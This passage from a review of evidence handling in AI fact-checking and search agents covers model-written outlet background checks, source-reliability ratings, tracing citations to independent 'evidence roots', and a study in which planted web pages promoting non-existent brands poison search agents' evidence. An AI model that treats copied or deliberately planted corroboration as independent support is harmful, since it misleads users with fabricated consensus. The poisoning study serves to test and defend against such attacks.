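The documents raised fact recall by at most three points across all eight models tested, and no model reached 30%. The store included the accessible pages that the reference checks cited, so much of the missing information was probably available, but the models often failed to find it or include it.

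Two of the researchers also rated 108 checks without knowing which model had written them. Most were clear and relevant, but fewer gave specific information that a reader could verify. Checks on local outlets did worst, with 71% scoring no more than 1 out of 3 for informativeness. The only information in one check was that there was no public record of *The Jackson Sun* failing a fact-check. A system that treated outlets with little background information as unreliable could therefore reject a small newspaper's accurate report on the opening of the Dunmere Bridge. The study did not test whether the checks improve verdicts.

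Reliability ratings may have their own biases. MEDIAREF uses a single organisation's judgement as its reference, and Nichols and colleagues acknowledge that web coverage varies between regions and languages. For AVeriTeC, Schlichtkrull and colleagues warned annotators about sites on a list of misinformation sources but did not ban them, partly because the list might include some sites by mistake. An unreliable site can also be useful evidence, for example by showing that a claim began as satire.

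A background check can partly answer this objection by giving its reasons. Readers can do little with the label "unreliable", but they can follow a link to a failed fact-check and decide whether the criticism is fair. This works only if the reasons are specific. One generated check described the *Daily Surge* as conservative without naming any position it had taken. Even a check with accurate links can mislead if it lists one outlet's errors and leaves out another's, so readers also need to know the criteria for inclusion.

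### Counting independent sources

Several reliable outlets can repeat the same mistake. Suppose a news agency wrongly reports that the Callow Tunnel opened in 1940, and five newspapers reprint it. A search returns the five newspapers and a council record that gives the date as 1929. Counting pages favours 1940 by five to one, but each date has only one original source.

Agreement between copies adds almost nothing to the evidence. If five newspapers each investigated a date, and each had an independent one-in-ten chance of error, all five would be wrong once in 100,000 cases. If all five copied one news agency's report, and the agency had the same chance of error, they would all be wrong one time in ten.

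Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, measure source independence by tracing each cited page to its "evidence root", the original source of its information. A language model checks, in order, whether an answer's main claim has relevant citations, whether at least two sources support it, and whether those sources have different roots. Later steps check how the answer handles disagreement, including whether it accounts for each source's authority and date. The assessment stops at the first failure.

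They applied this method to 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant that had all passed a correctness test. In 85 answers (33.2%), the supporting citations did not come from independent roots. Another 32 did not address a conflict between sources. Checking only whether an answer was correct or had citations would have missed both problems.

The method can be too strict because it fails any answer that relies on a single source. The council's own record might be enough to establish when the tunnel opened, and a second source that took the date from that record would add little.

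False corroboration is especially dangerous when someone creates it deliberately. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten search agents in a controlled collection of web pages, some of which promoted brands that did not exist. They kept the false claims the same but increased the apparent support that the pages gave them.

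The researchers scored the agents' final recommendations separately from their handling of evidence. A language model rated the quality and independence of the evidence from 0 to 2, based on whether the main claims could be traced to reliable and truly separate sources. For this rating, the researchers gave the model what the agent had read but did not tell it which brands were fake. In a separate assessment, they told the same model which brands were fake and had it rate how well the agent recognised unreliable evidence.

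On average, agents became worse at recognising false evidence as it appeared better supported. Without a warning in the prompt, their average recognition score fell from 1.02 to 0.33 out of 2. Warnings helped but did not remove the decline. When two of the agents searched in several steps instead of reading one fixed set of results, they recommended fake brands less often but did not consistently get better at recognising the false evidence. These were shopping questions, so the rates may not apply to fact-checking, where a claim may already have a long public record.
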